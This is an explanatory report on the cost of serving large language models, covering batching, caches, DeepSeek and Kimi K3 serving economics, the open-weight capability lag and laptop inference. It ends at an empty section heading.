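| Batch | Step time | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 ms | 124 | $4.48 |
| 8 | 8.1 ms | 124 | $0.56 |
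| 64 | 8.1 ms | 124 | $0.07 |
| 300 | 8.1 ms | 123 | $0.015 |
| 600 | 16.2 ms | 62 | $0.015 |

Serving many customers from one chip is the main reason a hosted model can be so cheap. Someone who rents the chip to run the model for one person pays 64 times as much per token as a host that serves 64 customers with the same chip and model at the same speed.

The saving ends when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Setting the two times equal gives the batch at which this happens:

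batch = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For this chip and 8-bit weights, the limit is about 300 requests, regardless of the model's size. Each request beyond that adds its own arithmetic time to the step, which slows every answer without making any of them cheaper.

These costs exclude cache reads, idle time, the prefill, and the time chips spend communicating when a model needs several of them. They are also based on each chip's peak rate, which no chip reaches in practice. A host pays for its chips around the clock, so if requests keep them busy for only a quarter of the time, the $0.07 becomes $0.28.

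Even so, when Erdil extended the model to cover several chips, its results came fairly close to hosts' actual prices and speeds for two Llama 3 models in 2024. Apart from one host with specially designed chips, the fastest host reached at least about half the calculated maximum speed, and hosts seemed to charge less than twice what they paid to rent their chips.

A host with several chips can also offer faster service. If it splits one copy of a model across more chips, each chip has fewer weights to read, and a step takes less time until communication delays outweigh the gain. In Erdil's model, the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, so a host's price depends partly on how fast its service is. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures chips, describe the same trade-off between the speed each user gets and the total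 output of each chip.

Speculative decoding also uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast component guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one step. If several are right, the chip produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token at a time, and the extra predictions can serve as guesses. The technique helps most in small batches, because in very large ones the arithmetic units are already busy and checking wrong guesses takes capacity from useful work.

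### Why long texts cost more

Users in a batch share the weights, but each private conversation has its own cache. The table below adds cache reads to the example to show how much difference they make. It assumes V3's 70 KB of cache per token and an H100 with 80 GB of memory, of which the weights take up 27 GB.

| Text per user | Cache per user | Users at once | Step time | Cost per million tokens |
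|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.07 GB | 64 | 9.4 ms | $0.08 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.56 GB | 64 | 18.8 ms | $0.16 |
| 32,000 tokens | 2.24 GB | 23 | 23.4 ms | $0.57 |

At 8,000 tokens, the 64 caches together are larger than the weights, and the step takes more than twice as long. At 32,000 tokens, only 23 users fit in memory, so each read of the weights serves fewer people, and the cost rises to eight times the original $0.07. More memory would allow larger batches, but reading each user's 2.24 GB cache would still take 0.67 milliseconds, or $0.37 per million tokens, regardless of batch size.

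### Why a mixture of experts needs more users

Most of V3's layers have 256 experts. Each token goes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens use. Two users' tokens will usually go to different experts, so the chip has to read more weights as the batch grows.

If the model assigned tokens to experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 222 of the 256 experts. The server would have to read almost the whole model, but each expert would process only two or three tokens. An expert receives, on average, one token for every 32 in the batch, so the batch would need 2,048 tokens for 64 to share each expert, as they share the weights of the dense model. Mazurek and Schreiber conclude that a mixture of experts needs many more users to achieve the same economy of scale, and that one server may not have enough memory for all their caches.

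DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over many servers. Each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from many users. This leaves more memory for caches and keeps each expert busy. Mazurek and Schreiber cite measurements by the search company Perplexity, which found that output per server rose as it added servers to the group.

This requires more communication between chips, since each token may have to be sent to nine experts in every layer. DeepSeek splits each batch in two, so that the chips can process one half while data for the other half is in transit. It also runs prefill and decoding on separate servers, because a long prompt would otherwise interrupt answers already in progress. Anyone who downloads the weights still needs specialised software and enough customers to fill the batches to serve the model this way.

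### A day of DeepSeek's serving costs

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's chips processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from saved caches, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800, the day cost $87,072, which implies an average of 1,814 chips in use.

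DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned by billing every token at R1's prices. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists those prices.

| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, from saved caches | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Input, new | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

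DeepSeek's theoretical revenue was exactly $562,027. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost, the percentage many headlines used, and 84.5% of the revenue. Anthropic's margin is almost the same, at 85%, but it is based on what customers actually paid rather than on theoretical revenue.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical amount, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, because its website and app were free, it charged less for V3 than for R1, and it gave discounts at night. Collecting 15.5% of the theoretical amount would have covered the $87,072 in costs, but DeepSeek has not published how much it collected. The $87,072 excludes research, training and staff.

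The disclosure is more useful as evidence of cost. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of DeepSeek's post, gives average rates of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second. These must be rates for eight-chip servers, though the translation attributes them to single chips. At these rates, the day's tokens would occupy about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, or 1,808 chips, which almost exactly matches the figure of 1,814. At $16 an hour, a server reads input, including the cached part, for about $0.06 per million tokens and produces output for about $0.30 per million, one-seventh of R1's output price at the time.

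Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each server must have been generating about 700 answers at a time, or almost 90 per chip. Each new token was generated from an average of 4,989 preceding tokens. At 70 KB per token, the caches for 90 answers fill about 31 GB of a chip's memory. At Llama's 516 KB per token, they would need more than 200 GB, far more than the chip has. The compressed cache is therefore a large part of why such large batches are possible.

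DeepSeek has another advantage over a company that only hosts models. When demand fell at night, it moved chips from serving to research and training. A host with no research of its own has to find other customers for those hours or pay for idle chips.

In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described a system that used DeepSeek's serving techniques on 96 H100 chips with the open-source program SGLang. For prompts of 2,000 tokens, the system generated 22,300 tokens per second per server at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. The $0.20 matches the cost of running eight chips at $2 an hour each at that speed, so it seems to leave out the servers that process the prompts, and it assumes that the chips are always busy. Still, the result shows how soon other hosts can match a developer's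 serving costs once the weights are public.

### What changed in DeepSeek-V4

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Both accept up to a million tokens of text. Long texts have become common because people increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and reread a growing record of what they have done.

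According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when the text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a cache 10% of the size. V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation per token as V3.2 and a cache 7% of the size.

V4 does this by storing a summary of the text instead of an entry for every token. Some layers merge small groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and use only the entries that seem most relevant. Other layers merge much larger groups and use all the resulting entries. The latest tokens are also kept unmerged, because the words just before a new token usually matter most.

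The savings apply to very long texts. In a short conversation there is little cache to compress, and most of the computation uses the weights. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so a short answer from it probably takes more computation than one from V3.2. DeepSeek also saves memory by storing the weights of V4's experts in 4 bits. Current chips do 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, although DeepSeek expects that future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

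V4-Pro was also more expensive to train than V3. The amount of arithmetic in pre-training is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. By that measure, V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, took about three times as much arithmetic as V3. At V3's cost per operation, that would be about $16 million, excluding post-training and research.

In September DeepSeek went further with V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's and about an eightieth of V3's. Neighbouring layers share cache entries instead of each storing their own, and the entries use 4-bit numbers. A million tokens fit in less than 1 GB, compared with 70 GB at V3's rate. (A small additional cache for the latest tokens does not grow with the text.)

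The new model also reduces the compute needed for prefill. Its lower 20 layers process the whole prompt and supply the cache entries for the upper 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating output.

Agents benefit most from the lower price of cached input because they read much more than they write. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project whose agents used 75.1 billion DeepSeek tokens in about a month. All but 1.41 billion came from saved caches. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, the 73.7 billion cached tokens would cost $221, compared with $11,054 if they were billed as new input.

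V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache than V4-Flash but larger weights. It has 552 billion main parameters, and its files take up about 510 GB, three times as much as V4-Flash's. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), by the server rental company Yotta Labs, estimates that V4-Flash ran on two H200 chips and that V4.1-Flash needs a server with eight. The smaller cache is worth the larger weights for DeepSeek, which holds the caches of many long conversations. For an organisation with a few users, the larger weights raise the cost of getting started. Whether self-hosting pays then depends on how many tokens the organisation uses, as the case of Kimi K3 shows.

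### Prices and costs

*DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) dates a permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro's price to May 22. The cut brought the price to $0.87 per million output tokens, which implies a launch price of $3.48. In August, DeepSeek raised prices and began charging double during Beijing's business hours on weekdays. The last two rows come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| V4-Pro, price per million tokens | Input, cache hit | Input, new | Output |
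|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, April 2026 | not available | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| After the May cut | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Since August 16, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| Since August 16, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 |

Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026) reported that the peak price of output rose from 6 to 27 yuan and the price of cached input rose by 1,100%. The bill for an agent that relied heavily on cached input could therefore have risen by a far larger percentage than the price of output did.

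Strong closed models still cost much more. At V4-Pro's launch, output tokens cost about seven times as much with Claude Opus 4.7 and between eight and nine times as much with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens, now costs five times V4-Pro's peak price and ten times its off-peak price. But when DeepSeek released the preview, it itself estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. A stronger model may also finish a task with fewer tokens or fewer failed attempts, so the price gap per completed task can be smaller than the gap per token.

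DeepSeek's price advantage has nearly disappeared among smaller models. Franzen (2026) reported on the news site VentureBeat that V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million new input tokens, $0.003 per million cached ones and $0.60 per million output tokens, and twice as much at peak times. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, which came out less than two weeks later, costs $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50 for the same types of token. Luna is cheaper for a short question, but not always for an agent that rereads a lot of cached text. In an invented example where an agent reads 98 million cached tokens and 2 million new ones and writes half a million, Luna costs $1.43. V4.1-Flash costs $0.89 off-peak, at night in Beijing, and $1.79 at peak times, during the working day there.

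These prices are a poor guide to cost. V4-Pro has had the same number of parameters since April, but its output price fell by 75% and then rose to more than four times the reduced level. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) estimated in June that a host could serve V4-Pro for $0.156 per million output tokens. The estimate assumed prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user, and Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 chips closely enough to divide the model's experts among them. DeepSeek's price at the time was more than five times the estimate, and its current peak price is 25 times the estimate.

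DeepSeek's own costs are probably higher than $0.156, since US export rules restrict its access to such chips and no host keeps its machines fully used all day. But its costs are unlikely to have more than quadrupled in August, so a shortage of chips during working hours is a likelier reason for the price rise. In its announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) writes that peak and off-peak pricing helps to balance demand. It attributes the new model's lower prices to the more efficient design, and in that case price and cost fell together.

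Competition also affects prices. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* notes that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% the day before DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash in July. Either OpenAI had been earning a very high margin on that model, or it decided to accept a very low one. Investors can also subsidize low prices for a while, and DeepSeek raised its first outside funding that month, from Tencent and others.

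Serving costs keep falling after a model's release. Shan and colleagues found that better software alone raised V4-Pro's output per unit of electrical power on Nvidia's B200 chips by about two thirds in six weeks. On AMD's MI355X chips, output rose more than a hundredfold in a month, but the first version was so slow that hardly anyone could have used it. Engineers from the chipmakers and open-source projects did most of this work in public, so any host of V4-Pro can use it. Because the weights are also public, outsiders can measure what a well-run host needs to spend. Claude's customers could judge its serving costs only by its price until Anthropic filed its prospectus.

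## Kimi K3: open weights that need a data centre

Moonshot, a Beijing company, began selling access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27 under its own licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Anyone can download it, but no laptop can run it and few companies own servers that can. Whether an organisation should run K3 itself or pay a host depends mainly on how many tokens it uses.

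### How much memory K3 takes

K3 is a mixture of experts that uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits each. It introduced this quantization during training, so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. The rule for memory gives:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB

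The files are somewhat larger, at 1,561 GB when Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded them. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1,488 GB. Moonshot also left some parts unquantized, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text, and the experts that every token uses. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the full list. If the unquantized parts contain about 50 billion parameters at 16 bits each, they account for the remaining 73 GB.

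The smallest recommended Nvidia set-up is one server with eight B300 chips or two servers with eight B200s each, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used open-source program for serving models. One server with eight B200s is not quite enough. Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 older H100s.

| Chips | Total memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
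| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | does not fit |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| 64 B300 | 18,432 GB | 16,871 GB |

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, eight times the minimum. Each token uses only one twenty-seventh of the weights, but the server must hold all of them in memory because the next token may use any expert. In nearly every layer, K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, plus two that all tokens use. If tokens spread evenly, each of the 896 receives one token for every 56 in the batch. For each to receive 64 tokens, the batch needs 3,584 tokens, compared with 2,048 for DeepSeek-V3.

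Each conversation in the batch also takes up memory. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use a fixed-size store instead of a cache that grows with the text. Based on the published dimensions, these stores total about 0.2 GB per conversation at two bytes per number. The other 24 layers add roughly 28 KB per token, well under half of what V3 needs. An agent working with 100,000 tokens of text therefore needs about 3 GB.

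Eight B300s have room for about 250 such conversations, so each expert would process four or five tokens at a time. Sixty-four B300s have room for about 5,600, or 100 tokens per expert. Eight times as many chips can hold more than 20 times as many conversations because the weights take up most of the first eight chips' memory. These are upper limits, since servers often keep copies of some data on several chips.

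The chips also have to exchange data in every layer, so Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends a "supernode", a large group of chips with very fast connections between them, for efficiency. A smaller group can still be fast for a few people. On 16 chips of Nvidia's GB300 system, vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user, and 370 with speculative decoding. But dividing the model that way leaves less room for caches and produces fewer tokens in total.

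### When self-hosting pays

Suppose an organisation rents 64 chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour, an assumed price:

64 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours = $1.68 million

At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $6 per million. The organisation could buy 280 billion tokens for $1.68 million. If it uses fewer than that in a year, the hosted service is cheaper.

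About 70 billion of those tokens would be output. K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens per task on AA-Briefcase, a test of long agent tasks, so 70 billion would cover about 1,600 such tasks a day for a year.

The break-even point rises if self-hosting costs more or the hosted service costs less. The second row below adds four engineers at a hypothetical $250,000 each. In the third, 90% of input is cached, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Moonshot reports a higher cached share for coding. The fourth uses the prices of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which are a third lower.

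| Case | Self-hosting cost per year | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even, tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only, K3's launch prices | $1.68m | $6.00 | 280 billion |
| Four engineers | $2.68m | $6.00 | 447 billion |
| 90% of input cached | $1.68m | $4.18 | 403 billion |
| K3.1 Pro's prices | $1.68m | $4.00 | 420 billion |
| All three changes | $2.68m | $2.79 | 963 billion |

The rent matters as much. Each extra dollar per chip-hour adds 93 billion tokens to the first row.

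An organisation that uses only 140 billion tokens a year pays $12 in rent per million tokens, twice Moonshot's launch price. To match the launch price, it would have to use 280 billion tokens a year. If staff use the model only during 2,000 working hours, the chips stand idle for more than three quarters of the year and would have to process about 39,000 tokens per second during those hours to reach that total.

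Sixty-four chips could probably handle that. Scaling DeepSeek's published serving figures by active parameters suggests a capacity of about 110,000 tokens per second, though the models and chips differ. A host that ran the chips at that rate all year would pay only about $0.47 in rent per million tokens.

Large hosts come much closer to this than a single organisation can. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models. At that rate, it processes 280 billion tokens in about ten minutes.

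Smaller set-ups break even at fewer tokens. Eight B300s at the same $3 would cost $210,000 a year and break even at 35 billion tokens. But they serve far fewer people at once, and newer chips may well rent for more than $3. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts K3, says that a commercial service needs a larger set-up than the smallest one that can load the model.

Self-hosting K3 therefore makes financial sense for hosts, large software companies and other organisations that use hundreds of billions of tokens a year. A bank or government agency might accept a higher cost to keep its data on its own machines. Renting is affordable for short projects. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, so a university group could spend a week studying K3's weights directly for about $11,000. Most other users will go through a host, and they can choose between several because the weights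 are public.

### How K3 compares with closed models

At release, K3 came close to the best closed models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was six points above GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 was up to three points ahead, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed both and that the difference was noticeable in use.

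In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 roughly matched Fable 5 and Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. K3 scored 88.3, Fable 5 88.0 and Sol 88.8. K3 trailed Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 43.5 without tools compared with 53.3. A few of K3's wins are less impressive than they look. For example, it beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

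K3 was also cheaper than Fable 5, but slower. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.04 for Sol. It also found that K3 averaged 56 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. K3 took many steps and wrote a lot, and Moonshot's service was slow.

In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters as K3 but received much more reinforcement learning. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were public. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) points out that the launch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens was half that of Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5, at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon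 each scored 53.

K3.1 Pro's 55 is a big improvement on K3. K3 scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder. On a nearly identical version of the new index, K3 scores only 44, according to *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis). The extra training therefore added about 11 points in three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also overtook its open-weight rivals, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a newer version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

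K3.1 Pro does less well in everyday use. In November it ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how people's real sessions with agents turn out. The ranking is based on signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands in more than 17,500 sessions, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Open-weight models tend to look most competitive when they are released. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. By December, after new closed releases, it was 11 to 12 points behind (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)).

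### Why estimates of the lag differ

One way to measure the capability lag is to count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given test score. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, just over four months later. The same method, applied to 17 benchmarks before K3 came out, gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

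The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more on public test questions or similar tasks, which raises scores more than it improves the models. But testers also tend to run private questions through independent hosts, to keep the questions from the model's maker, and some hosts serve a slightly worse copy of the model. When that happens, the host causes part of the longer lag.

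Epoch AI instead combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap looks larger in points than in months, because Epoch AI compares 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Individual scores are uncertain too. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before. The uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it could have been weaker than GPT-5, which was eight months older, or about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week. The average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

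Cloutier and colleagues instead measure how long open-weight models take to match the first leading closed model of each new type. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. For agents, K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time has halved with each generation, though three generations are too few to establish a trend. They are also cautious about their own scores. K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

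The lag matters most for dangerous abilities, because it gives defenders time to prepare before those abilities appear in models whose safeguards users can remove. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

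On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models' ability. More importantly, the open-weight models it tested had yet to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

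Epoch AI has since measured a similar lag. In October, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking data before it published K3.1 Pro's weights. This may be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to train the skills back in.

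A lag of four to seven months in mid-2026 fits most of the evidence, with a longer one on unfamiliar problems. Forecasts for the coming years disagree more. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed models will pull ahead because their makers can learn from the work that customers do with their agents. Cloutier and colleagues think that competitors eventually work out every advance. Both could be right if open-weight developers keep catching up on well-known tasks while closed models stay ahead on new ones.

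### Why Moonshot publishes its weights

Moonshot said it published K3 to speed up the spread of advanced AI and to support research on artificial general intelligence (Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). There are also business reasons, which K3's size strengthens. Hardly any customers can run the model themselves, so publishing it mainly exposes Moonshot to competition from other hosts. Moonshot was the only host for the first 11 days and could not meet demand. It had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot therefore lacked the capacity to serve at least some of the customers who went to other hosts.

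Outside engineers also improve a published model for free. Moonshot released some of its code for running K3, and the vLLM team added support for more types of chip. An independent programmer then made the code faster on H100s, and the vLLM team adapted those changes for newer chips within a day. Another group trained and published the component that raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Moonshot can use all of these improvements in its own service.

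The third benefit is attention, which helps raise money. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers need to be seen keeping up with the best closed models to attract investors and users. Moonshot raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026, according to Forkast. Its backers include Alibaba, whose cloud business gains when more people run large open-weight models.

It is much less certain that sales can pay for this. Moonshot's revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of $200 million in April 2026, double the rate in March. The company has not said what K3 cost. If it trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, pre-training would have cost about $33 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. If final runs make up 10% to 23% of research compute, as at the developers Denain and Wu studied, all the research compute would have cost roughly $150 million to $350 million.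 This is a guess, and it excludes staff, serving and most of the cost of reinforcement learning. But it suggests that a year of revenue at April's rate would at best have barely covered the research.

K3's popularity has probably raised revenue a lot since then, and $15 per million output tokens allowed a large margin. That margin is hard to protect when other hosts can sell the same model, and Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's competitors also have far more money. The $3.9 billion it raised is about 40% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

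Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that weaker models would follow three to nine months later. K3.1 Pro shows no sign of such a decline, but it came out too early to test the prediction. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in July, according to a headline linked from 李 (2026), in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A listing would bring in more money and force Moonshot to publish its accounts, as listings did for MiniMax and Z.ai. If Moonshot ran out of money, K3's weights would still be available, but its users would have to find a successor from another developer.

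## Running a model on a laptop or phone

Kimi K3's files are more than a hundred times too large for a typical laptop. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and can run on a good laptop, such as Apple's MacBook Pro with the M4 Pro chip, 24 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A laptop's owner usually has one conversation at a time, so each read of the weights serves only that conversation instead of a batch. This limits the laptop's speed and, unless the owner would have bought the machine anyway, makes each token expensive.

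### How fast a laptop writes

To write one token, the laptop has to read all the weights once. Its speed therefore cannot exceed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Dividing 273 GB per second by 13.5 GB gives 20 tokens per second, or about 15 English words, which is faster than most people read.

Real speeds are lower than memory bandwidth alone would allow. *The LLM Time Machine*, a page of laptop benchmarks, reports 22 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, on a MacBook Pro with the newer M5 Max chip. Even the previous version of that chip could read 546 GB per second, enough to generate 40 tokens per second if the weights took up 13.5 GB. Part of the shortfall comes from the file format, a popular "4-bit" one that stores some weights more precisely and averages nearly 5 bits per weight. The weights then take up about 16 GB, which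 lowers the previous chip's limit to 33 tokens per second. The M5 Max therefore reached at most two thirds of its own limit. At the same efficiency, the M4 Pro would generate about 11 tokens per second.

Long texts slow the model further. The key-value cache grows by 64 KB per token, based on the dimensions Qwen publishes. At 32,000 tokens it takes up about 2 GB, which the laptop must read along with the weights, so the limit drops from 20 to about 17 tokens per second. Memory may run out before the text gets that long. By ApX's accounting, a 24 GB machine has room for about 48,000 tokens of text if the weights take exactly 4 bits each, but for only a few thousand if the weights are in the popular format.

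Before answering, the laptop also has to process the prompt, which takes about 54 billion operations per token. At an assumed 10 trillion operations per second, a 30,000-token document takes nearly three minutes.

The longest wait often comes from reasoning, which Qwen3.8-27B writes out by default before it answers. Artificial Analysis measured a 119-second wait for the first word of the answer on hosted services that write 64 tokens per second, which implies about 7,600 tokens of reasoning. The laptop would need more than six minutes to write those tokens at 20 tokens per second, and more than eleven minutes at 11 tokens per second. Users can shorten the reasoning or turn it off, but the model's score on the current Intelligence Index then falls from 20 to 16 at the low setting and to 10 with no reasoning.

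Speculative decoding, which works well for a single user, can raise this limit by checking several guessed tokens each time the weights are read. Qwen trained the model to predict several tokens ahead, so it can generate the guesses itself. If each reading of the weights yields two tokens on average, the limit doubles to 40 tokens per second.

A mixture-of-experts model can be even faster. Artificial Analysis now suggests Alibaba's newer Qwen4 35B A3B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At 4 bits the weights take up 17.5 GB, slightly too much for the 24 GB laptop once the other software is loaded. But the model uses only about 1.5 GB of them for each token, so a machine with the same bandwidth and more memory could generate up to 180 tokens per second.

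### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

In *Intelligence per Watt*, a study of local models by Stanford University and the company Together AI, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of difficult questions. Each halving of the number of bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 fields, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52.0% at 8 and 49.0% at 4. At 4 bits it gave about a tenth fewer correct answers than at 16, and energy use was more than two thirds lower.

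The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits, with 8 GB of weights. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher at 4 bits, with 7 GB of weights. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits is usually at least as good as a smaller one at 16 bits, and it can do more if the owner has enough memory to run it at 8 bits.

The loss varies between models. Qwen3.8 is based on the architecture of the Qwen3.5 series, and VentureBeat described 4-bit versions of that series as nearly lossless. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5.5 points, unless the newer models tolerate quantization better or the tests were easier. Neither finding applies directly to Qwen3.8-27B.

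Many quantized copies come from volunteers rather than from the model's maker. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models locally, and found that members often shared such copies without any standard test of their quality. Other members sometimes pooled their own measurements of 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit versions. Laptop users who want to know how much quantization has reduced a model's quality on a particular task may have to test it themselves.

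### What a million tokens cost

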